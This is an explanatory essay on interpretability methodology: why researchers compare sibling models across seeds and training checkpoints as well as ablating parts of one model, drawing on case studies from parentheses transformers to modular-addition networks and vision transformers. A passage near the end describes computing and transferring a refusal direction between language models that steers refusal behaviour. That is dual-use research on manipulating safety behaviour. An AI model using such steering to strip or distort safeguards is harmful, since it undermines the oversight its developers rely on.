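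Another argument is that every theory has to choose what to explain and what to treat as noise, and that AI researchers often make this choice without noticing. A team with several models that differ only in their random seed can average over them to learn how common the behaviour is, or compare them to learn why only some show it.

Naomi Saphra, a co-author, made a related argument three years earlier in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (*The Gradient*, 2023). She writes that Europeans believed for centuries that a bird was honoured to have a cuckoo's egg in its nest. This story fitted what people saw, and only the cuckoo's evolutionary history revealed that the host was being tricked. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at a finished network are prone to believing equally pleasing stories. A structure they find may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training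 that has no function.

Biderman and colleagues describe such a case. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image, and studying them once seemed a promising way to understand how the classifiers worked. Later research found that these neurons harmed performance, and then that they were left over from an early stage of training. Researchers who looked only at finished models that classify images well would have found these neurons and might easily have concluded that they made the models accurate.

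Saphra proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints from the same training run, which takes little extra work if the checkpoints exist. A checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared serves as a model that lacks it, but differs from the finished model in everything that training added since. If F was already present in that checkpoint, F alone is not sufficient for the behaviour. If F appeared at about the same time as the behaviour, the comparison cannot isolate F's role, because many other things appeared then too.

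She gives an example from her own work in which comparing models over time removed a doubt. Her co-authors had repeatedly trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the resulting models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. The team suspected that runs became trapped in different regions of parameter space. But one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other, leaving only a difference in speed to explain. When the team examined several checkpoints, models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster.

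An untrained network is even easier to obtain for comparison, since it has the architecture of the finished model but none of its learned abilities. According to Biderman and colleagues, two popular methods, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, produce plausible interpretations of such networks. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. If a method gives a similar account of a trained network and a random one, that account can't explain what the trained network has learned.

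Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions as well as observations of training. She also accepts that some simple claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the input, need no training history. In her account, comparing models or checkpoints therefore complements intervening in one model. Biderman and colleagues mention a study that combined the two. Its researchers saw that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improved. They then changed when that representation appeared, which confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

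### When nobody can train the model again

Critics can object that developers have not released other seeds for most models, especially the large ones that people care about most. Trott accepts this, but replies that whether findings generalise is just as important to the field even if it is difficult to investigate. He also notes that many questions don't require intermediate checkpoints, so a study can compare the final models from whatever seeds are available.

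Most of the available models trained from multiple seeds are small. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 50 training runs of language models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and attributes the upper limit to the cost of computing. Earlier collections include 25 runs of BERT and a set of GPT-2 runs at two sizes, the larger with 355 million parameters. Another team trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture from different seeds, but did not publish the checkpoints.

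Seeds can still matter in larger models than those in *PolyPythias*. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training a 1.3-billion-parameter model from eight seeds, on 100 billion tokens each time. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when the data order was the same and only the starting parameters differed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable. Siblings of that size can therefore look equally well trained but differ in what they can do. This training was short by commercial standards, so the result does not show that a second run of a commercial model would differ as much.

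*PolyPythias* offers ten sibling runs at each model size, which is enough for some comparisons. If half of all runs show a behaviour, about five of the ten will show it and five won't, which is enough to test one candidate explanation chosen in advance. Ten runs are too few to study rare behaviours. If 10% of runs show a behaviour, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will. Even if none does, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

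Repeating only the last stage of training may be more practical for a large model. Developers usually train a general base model first and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data, for instance to make it refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning one base model 50 times with different seeds takes far less compute than training 50 base models. Saphra's clusters of text classifiers came from repeated fine-tuning. The population is then the set of possible fine-tuning runs from that base model. If the base model already contains F, every run starts with it, so the comparison can show only whether fine-tuning kept F, removed it or changed how the model uses it.

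## Does intervening in a model show what sets it apart?

When a study includes no model that lacks the behaviour, an ablated model can serve as the comparison. But the ablated model lacks the behaviour because researchers removed part of it, while a sibling model that never showed the behaviour may lack it for some other reason.

Suppose the behaviour requires two attention heads, F and G. All 200 models in the population have F, but only 20 have G, so only those 20 show the behaviour. Ablating either head in any of those 20 models removes the behaviour, although only G distinguishes them from the other 180.

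A part can also separate the models that show the behaviour from the rest without contributing to it. Suppose that whatever leads training to produce G also produces a head H, whose output has no effect on later layers. H will be present in the 20 models and absent from the 180, but ablating it will change nothing. A part that is more common in models that show the behaviour may even work against it. For example, sports cars tend to have bigger brakes than family cars, so big brakes are a good sign that a car is fast, even though brakes only slow it down.

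### Four combinations

Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether a part matters inside a model and whether it distinguishes that model from others. The answers can combine in four ways, and each combination supports a different claim.

| | The part is more common in exhibiting models | The part is equally common in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it weakens the behaviour | It helps produce the behaviour in the model tested, and may explain why other models lack it | It helps produce the behaviour in the model tested, but something else explains why other models lack it |
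| Removing it does not weaken the behaviour | It predicts which models show the behaviour, but nothing indicates that it produces it | Neither test connects it to the behaviour |

A part that passes both tests is a good candidate for what sets the model apart. Adding that part to a model without the behaviour might still not produce the behaviour, because the part may depend on something else that the models that show the behaviour have in common. A part that fails both tests may still contribute to the behaviour, since other components can compensate when it is removed.

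### Heads that predict the nesting rule

The two tests can disagree in practice, as they did for the 270 small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on strings of parentheses. The models agreed on strings like their training data, and only out-of-distribution strings revealed whether a model followed the counting rule or the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule. A position is a violation if, counting from the left, the string has had more closing than opening parentheses by that point. In "))((", the first three positions are violations and the last is not. The models classify each string at an end marker, so the researchers measured each head's attention from that marker to every position. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to the other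 positions, regardless of which group gets more. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

The team could identify these heads using only familiar strings. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule and had no hierarchical heads. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the team counted a model as nesting if it rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96% were nesting models, and 68% of the nesting models had a hierarchical head. A team that examined only nesting models could have calculated only the 68% figure.

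The 96% would mean little if nearly all the models followed the nesting rule anyway, and two-layer models did tend to follow it. But the relation also held among models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. In each such group where OOD behaviour varied widely, the models without a hierarchical head had a median OOD accuracy no higher than the bottom quartile of those with one.

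### Removing the heads

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only when the last position in the string is a violation, and otherwise attends more to non-violations. Based on familiar strings, 81% of the models with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

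To test what the heads do, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, leaving the rest of the model intact. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less well, while models with sign-matching heads followed it better. So although both types of head were more common in nesting models, one supported the rule and the other suppressed it. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, so the opposite effects do not depend on changing all the heads at once.

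However, the ablation result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. They found it when they used the heads' attention on OOD strings. When they used attention on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types of head. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on OOD strings. Prediction and ablation still conflict, because heads classified on OOD strings also predict the nesting rule, and 94% of the models with such a head follow it.

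How the OOD strings are built suggests why sign-matching heads do harm. Every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to positions where nothing is wrong instead of the violations that should make the model reject the string. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning the nesting rule or mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but makes sign-matching heads more common.

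Violation-detecting heads pass both tests, so they are the better candidates for explaining why some models follow the nesting rule. But on familiar strings, only 17% of the models with hierarchical heads had a violation-detecting head, so these heads cannot explain the behaviour of most models that follow the rule.

### What the nesting models alone would have suggested

A team that studied only a nesting model with a sign-matching head could have reached several conclusions, depending on how it studied the head. If it only observed the head, it would see that the head tracks violations and that the model rejects strings with violations, and would naturally suppose that the head carries out the rule. If it ablated the head and tested the model on familiar strings, it would probably decide that the head hardly matters, since flattening all attention lowered accuracy on those strings by only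 0.6% on average. If it tested the ablated model on OOD strings instead, it would find that the head weakens the rule.

That last conclusion would be right about the model. But in the population, models without such heads follow the nesting rule less often, and the conclusion might lead the team to expect them to follow it more often. The team could have corrected that expectation only by studying the counting models.

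The choice of test strings matters almost as much as the choice of model. Across models, the effect of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on OOD ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

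Of the 30 one-layer models that the team trained without weight decay, 18 judged out-of-distribution strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have relied on this shortcut for strings like those in training, because it wrongly accepts half of those they should reject. The shortcut is probably a leftover from early training that other parts of the model override on familiar strings. A researcher who tested the models only on familiar strings would have no reason to suspect it.

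### A second population of 79 language models

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 79 closely related small language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in an out-of-distribution sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary belongs to the clause "who doesn't sing".

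Here the researchers looked for heads that, just before the model begins the question, put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head in their first three layers. Having one again predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule, though less precisely than in the parentheses task. Of the models with the head, 76% moved the main auxiliary in more than half of the OOD cases. But the heads had no detectable role in producing this behaviour. Ablating them changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models still handled familiar sentences perfectly.

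So the reversal found with parentheses did not recur. Li and colleagues call the reversal "a proof of existence" rather than a general result. They also acknowledge that both tasks are artificial, that they knew the rules in advance, and that they could train hundreds of models, which is seldom possible with the systems people use. In larger models, chance differences between training runs may matter less, and single heads may have less distinct roles. The experiments show that a head can mark a rule without supporting it, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

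### Circuits that omit a model's mistakes

Ablation can also miss what separates one prompt from another within the same model. To validate a circuit, researchers often keep its components working, replace activity in the rest of the model with averages, and check that the behaviour persists. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that pass this check also reproduce the model's mistakes.

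In one test, Zhang and colleagues used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small chooses between the two names in a sentence. Wang and colleagues had traced this task to 26 attention heads. The full model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared its choices with those of the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. The circuits matched the model's choice on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

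The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors made by GPT-2 small, the model it is meant to explain. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right name on the remaining prompts that the model got wrong, nearly 85% of them. An average over all prompts barely reflects this because errors are so rare. A program that always gave the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the prompts, slightly more often than the circuit does, but would reproduce none of the model's errors.

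If the behaviour is answering correctly, the model's errors are the cases that don't show it. The circuit helps produce the correct answers but leaves out most of what causes the errors. Zhang and colleagues found much of the missing part by adding 63 head outputs at particular positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

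Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given, which has no bearing on who receives it. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", with what they read from "snack" in "gave a snack to". The extended circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced. The object had been affecting which name the model chose, but the original circuit left out this influence because the model usually gets the name right despite it.

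The gap might arise because a model is often nearly undecided when it makes a mistake, so a small disturbance could reverse its choice. To check this, the team compared errors with correct answers on which the model had been equally undecided. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. But on some other tasks the gap shrank or vanished under the same comparison, and one automatically found circuit for completing descriptions of computer code matched errors slightly more often than correct answers.

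Including more errors in the search does not fully solve the problem either. On a set of difficult science questions, Google's Gemma-2 model was wrong on 38.4% of the examples that the researchers used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

### Neurons that respond to one class

Ablation studies gave conflicting evidence about how much image classifiers depend on the class-selective neurons that Biderman and colleagues describe as left over from early training. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network depended on it. Other studies found that removing selective neurons impaired the recognition of particular classes, or that removing many at once did more harm than removing one.

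Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation could not settle whether networks need such neurons. It tests only what happens when a network loses a neuron that was present throughout training, and duplicates elsewhere in the network can hide the loss. They compared networks trained to have different amounts of selectivity instead. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

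(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activity for the class it responds to most and r is its average activity for all other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. During training, they rewarded or penalised the average score along with the network's accuracy.

In one type of network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, the researchers reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Encouraging more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the networks had not moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a summary for general readers, compares studying selective neurons to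 studying a car's exhaust to find out what propels the car.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed larger networks through training and found a more complicated pattern than earlier work had. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. In the finished networks, removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training made the networks less accurate, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

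So early selectivity helps separate networks that learn well from those that learn badly, even though many of the resulting selective neurons contribute little to the finished network. Ablating neurons in a finished network cannot show that selectivity mattered earlier in training. Leavitt and Morcos compared networks with high and low selectivity throughout training, so they could not tell when it mattered. Both studies used image classifiers, and neither found that selective neurons are useless in the layers closest to the output.

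### Induction heads and learning from context

For induction heads, intervention and comparison at first supported the same conclusion. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

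Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved suddenly when induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer, but they also lack anything else a second layer could provide. The researchers therefore altered the architecture to change whether and when induction heads could form, and the jump changed accordingly. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers considered this strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but for large models they had mainly correlations, which they warned could have other explanations.

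Another experiment with small transformers supports the causal claim for simple tasks. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer models to label items using examples in the prompt, and their accuracy jumped when induction heads formed in the second layer. When the researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output but kept the induction heads intact, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The first-layer heads were therefore not solving the task on their own.

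The agreement weakens for more abstract tasks. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. Their ablations indicated that function-vector heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning. The two groups shared few heads, but function-vector heads also scored fairly high on tests for induction. A researcher who looked only for induction could therefore attribute another mechanism's effects to it.

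*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead changed the training, removing the training signal from tokens that an induction head could predict. This reduced the training pressure to copy. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and the usual sudden jump did not occur. They could still learn tasks from examples when the answer did not appear in the prompt. For such tasks, strong induction heads do not seem to distinguish models that can learn in context from those that cannot. However, the models still had some induction heads, so the experiment does not show that the ability can develop without any.

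These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use "in-context learning" for different behaviours. Olsson and colleagues chose an overall measure and conceded that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. Induction heads may produce the ability to continue a repeated sequence and also distinguish models that have it from models that don't, but they may do neither for the ability to infer a task from examples.

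### Prediction and mechanism as separate goals

Defenders of single-model studies can reply that none of this counts against them. Their goal is to explain how a model works, and a correct explanation is still correct if it fails to predict which other models will behave the same way. Li and colleagues largely agree that the goals differ. They use attention patterns as evidence of the rule a model follows, whether or not the patterns help carry out that rule. They compare this to correlational research in genetics, such as the finding that links red hair to the effect of painkillers.

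Another point in the defenders' favour is that comparison alone would have misled Li and colleagues. They would have found that nesting models tend to have sign-matching heads and could easily have concluded that the heads carry out the nesting rule. They learned otherwise by intervening in the models.

Researchers who want only to predict behaviour may not need to look inside models. Li and colleagues tested several predictors on models they had set aside, scoring each by the probability that it ranked a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hierarchical heads scored 0.85, while three settings known before training (the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay) scored 0.95. But the heads did better than the settings, 0.73 to 0.54, when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent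 from the models used to fit the predictor.

The reply does not justify ablating a part in one model and then claiming that the part explains why this model has the behaviour and others do not. That claim compares models, and G and F in the example of 200 models would pass the same ablation test. A researcher who finds a reliable marker of the behaviour also cannot assume that strengthening the marker will strengthen the behaviour. For example, a developer choosing among finished models could reasonably treat a sign-matching head as evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, but would do better to remove the head if the goal were to make that model follow the rule more closely.

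## Do models that behave alike work alike?

If every model that shows a behaviour produces it by the same mechanism, a researcher can learn how all of them work by studying one. If there are several mechanisms, the researcher learns about only one of them and cannot tell from that model how many others exist. Interpretability researchers call the first possibility the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits.

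### A behaviour with two mechanisms

Suppose again that 20 of 200 sibling models show a behaviour, but ten produce it with feature F and the other ten with a different feature, G. The 180 models that don't show the behaviour have neither feature.

A team that studies one exhibiting model is equally likely to find F or G. If it finds F, ablation removes the behaviour, and the team can correctly say that F produces the behaviour in that model. But only nine of the other 19 exhibiting models also use F, so the team would be wrong to assume that they all do. Examining a few more models usually exposes the mistake. Two exhibiting models chosen at random use the same mechanism 47% of the time, but five all use the same one only 3% of the time. A rarer mechanism is easier to miss. If 10% of exhibiting models used G, five chosen at random would all use F 59% of the time, and the team would need to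 examine 29 for a 95% chance of seeing G at least once.

A team that looks for what all 20 models share will reject both F and G, because each is missing from ten of them. It will keep only features that all 20 have for some other reason, such as a head that attends to the previous token.

Comparing all 200 models works better. F and G are each present in ten of the 20 exhibiting models and in none of the other 180, so each is a strong marker of the behaviour. But a team that accepts only a feature that separates the groups perfectly will find nothing. Small samples are also a problem, because unrelated features can match the behaviour by chance. With five models from each group, the team might find F in three of the exhibiting models and none of the rest. Any unrelated feature present in three of the ten models has a 1 in 12 chance of producing that pattern, so among 144 such features, about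 12 would seem to be as strong a marker as F.

The team could search for pairs of features instead, since having either F or G separates the groups perfectly. But 144 candidates make 10,296 pairs. If each candidate is unrelated to the behaviour and present in half of all models, an average of about 2.4 pairs will separate two groups of five models by chance, compared with 0.14 single candidates. Testing on held-out models therefore matters even more when a behaviour may have several mechanisms.

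Averaging can hide both mechanisms completely. Suppose half the models that show a behaviour use mechanism F and half use mechanism G. A team measures something that equals +1 in models that use F, −1 in models that use G and 0 in models that don't show the behaviour. The average is 0 both for models that show the behaviour and for models that don't, even though the measurement is nonzero in every model that shows it.

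Simpler models in genomics show a similar problem. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) reconstructed a published method for finding genes associated with a disease and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging across the refits gave a list of 50 important genes, but no refit contained more than 23 of them and no gene on the list appeared in all 20, so the list did not describe any model that had been fitted. Averages of internal measurements across neural networks carry the same risk, although the gene lists show only which inputs a model relies on, not its mechanism.

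### Five ways for two circuits to be the same

Before researchers can count mechanisms, they have to decide when two models have the same one. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- Functional: their components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
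- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of the model's parameters or activations.

He thinks that only functional correspondence is strictly necessary, and compares models to species that evolved different ways of doing the same thing. The other four can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, or show how they differ. Induction heads do well on these criteria. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to occupy similar relative depths, and by definition work with a head that attends to the previous token.

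Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He gave each model passages from ten English stories at 16 points in its training and calculated each head's average attention to the previous token.

In all 36 models, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. A single curve based only on the training step predicted how strongly each model's top head attended to the previous token, with an R-squared of .95. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest models, they appeared in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others, and position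 varied more between sizes.

Trott cites earlier work that also found regular timing. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models and found that the circuits developed along similar paths in models of different sizes.

This is good evidence that training regularly produces certain components, but weaker evidence that one behaviour has one mechanism. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and, as he points out, did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions. He also chose them partly because they are simple and useful to almost any language model, so they were likely to be more uniform across models than most features. In the example above, all 20 models that show the behaviour could develop such a head at the same step and still divide evenly between F and G.

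### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If two models work alike, a tool built from the internals of one should work in the other. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 language models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

One of their tools was a refusal direction. They gave a model 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, averaged its internal state over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction to the model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests. To carry the direction to a second model, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear regression that predicts the second model's state from the first's. They then used this map to translate the direction. They measured success as

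recovery = (effect of the carried direction − baseline) / (effect of the target's own direction − baseline)

If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 80% with its own direction and 60% with a carried one, recovery is 75%.

A map fitted only on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the refusal effect on average. When the team added unlabelled harmful and harmless requests to the fitting data, recovery rose to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. The team also transferred a direction that picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions and one that detects whether a review is positive.

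| | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With prompts like those the tool is for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, recovery | 54% | 102% |
| Correct answers on ARC, a science test, recovery | 16% | 88% |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, recovery | 77% | 98% |
| Sentiment, accuracy (the target's own tool scores 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

Refusal transferred as well between model families as within them, and a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter model worked in a 70-billion-parameter one. With only 16 requests of each kind, 97% of runs recovered at least 80% of the effect, but the weakest run recovered only 44%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2% of the effect.

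Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that its mechanism corresponds across models. The 102% result may not show this, because the map's data included both harmful and harmless requests. If the first model's state distinguishes the two kinds, the regression can learn where the second model places each. It could then reconstruct the second model's own direction even if the two models use the distinction differently. The 54% result is better evidence, because that map was fitted without any requests chosen for being harmful.

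The averages for refusal and correct answers also exclude target models in which the tool had little effect to recover. For example, Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests, so the team excluded it as a target for refusal but kept it as a source of directions. This exclusion is reasonable because calculating recovery would otherwise mean dividing by a number near zero. But the refusal result therefore covers only transfer into models that show the behaviour, and it cannot show whether the direction distinguishes them from models that seldom refuse.

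Other directions may transfer less well. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that it changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. They also note that they have not tested whether whole circuits transfer. Two models could represent harmfulness along corresponding directions but compute it with different components.

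### The clock and the pizza

In a well-known case, researchers reported different mechanisms for the same behaviour, modular addition. This is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms that give perfect answers.

Both algorithms place the 59 numbers around a circle, so that the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, and gives each possible answer c the score

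cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest when c is the correct sum. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

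The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet, so it gives little indication of which answer is correct. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

The team also used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a network whose attention was fixed to be uniform, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In a network with ordinary attention, it did not. Both networks got every sum right when intact. When the researchers kept only one of the first network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy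 was 91.4%. The second network's accuracy did not depend on the difference in this way, so the damaged networks failed on different sums.

Most of this variety came from changes in design. The team varied how much of the ordinary attention each network kept. Networks switched from pizza to clock as that amount rose, and wider networks switched at higher amounts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against generalising across architectures than across seeds. Some networks near the boundary may have used both algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

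Zhong and colleagues also selected which networks to explain. Their main plots include only runs that reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers passed their test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left the algorithms of those networks for later research. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used a similar method. Even so, the clock and pizza algorithms may describe only a minority of the networks that learned to add.

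### Attempts to find one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

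The networks do something similar but less exact. Neurons that use the same circle narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle. Neurons that use other circles narrow it down to other sets, and only the correct answer is in all of them. The paper compares the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. As evidence, the team replaced neurons with simple fitted waves in networks with many different designs and training settings, and the networks stayed accurate.

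Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They found that most neurons in the first layer after attention add a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

Here n is the modulus, f identifies the circle the neuron uses, and φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons together encode the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are independent, the neurons encode the two points separately. Neither case gives the clock's sum of angles. The team examined one of the trained clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the pizza's pattern there too. However, networks that received the two inputs side by side, rather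 than added together, encoded the two points separately.

These two papers share several authors, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. McCracken and colleagues also say they do not know why one-layer networks without learned embeddings use every available frequency (29 circles for a modulus of 59), while comparable networks with learned embeddings use between three and seven.

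Whether all these networks work alike therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. The remainder algorithm may be enough for someone who wants to know what strategy networks use for modular addition, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing how its answers depend on the difference between a and b. An even more detailed description could distinguish between networks that both use the pizza algorithm. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues checked the output of one step in the pizza algorithm for every input and established that it doubles an angle, but they didn't work out how the network does the doubling. Two pizza networks could in principle double the angle differently.

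### Three seeds, three patterns

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found variety among image models of the same design. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Most vision transformers that classify images also have an extra token, whose final state determines the model's answer. Researchers often apply the model's final step to each patch as well, to map how strongly each patch suggests the correct class. If the model recognises an elephant, they expect the patches that show the elephant to score highest.

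The paper calls a model aligned if the object's patches score higher on average than the background in at least two thirds of images, inverted if they do so in fewer than a third, and unexplainable if the share is in between. Most of the published classifiers the team tested were aligned, but four were inverted. Every model trained to match images with captions was inverted, including several versions of OpenAI's CLIP.

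To find out what determines the pattern, the team trained small transformers on artificial images, each with a small object hidden in random noise. It used three seeds for each of 147 combinations of task and data. In one combination, the models learned to match images with paired descriptions. One seed produced an aligned model, another an inverted model and the third an unexplainable one. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could have drawn any of three conclusions about what such models' patches represent, depending on the seed.

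The team chose this combination to show that such a split can happen, so it does not indicate how often different seeds produce different patterns. Across the experiments, the contrast between object and background strongly influenced which pattern was most common. Performance differences do not explain the split, because models trained on the same task performed about equally well.

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that the pattern can vary even when behaviour stays the same. They built a one-layer transformer with an adjustable number, α, that scales what the attention layer passes on. On average, the map is aligned when α is positive and inverted when α is −1 or less. As α becomes very large in either direction, the difference between object and background disappears. The model's output scores are exactly the same in each case, so no behavioural test could tell these versions apart.

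This is a serious problem for using patch maps to decide whether two models work alike. It is weaker evidence that the models have different mechanisms, because the maps show what the patches seem to contain, not the computation that produces the answer. In the constructed transformer, the token that determines the answer computes the same optimal rule for every α. Two models can therefore look different under one interpretability method even if they reach their answers in essentially the same way.

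### What would settle the question for one behaviour

Researchers can settle the question for one behaviour in one population of models, but not for all behaviours at once. They first need to test the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Otherwise they may group together models that follow different rules, like the parentheses models of Li and colleagues. They also need to decide in advance at what level of detail two mechanisms must match to count as the same.

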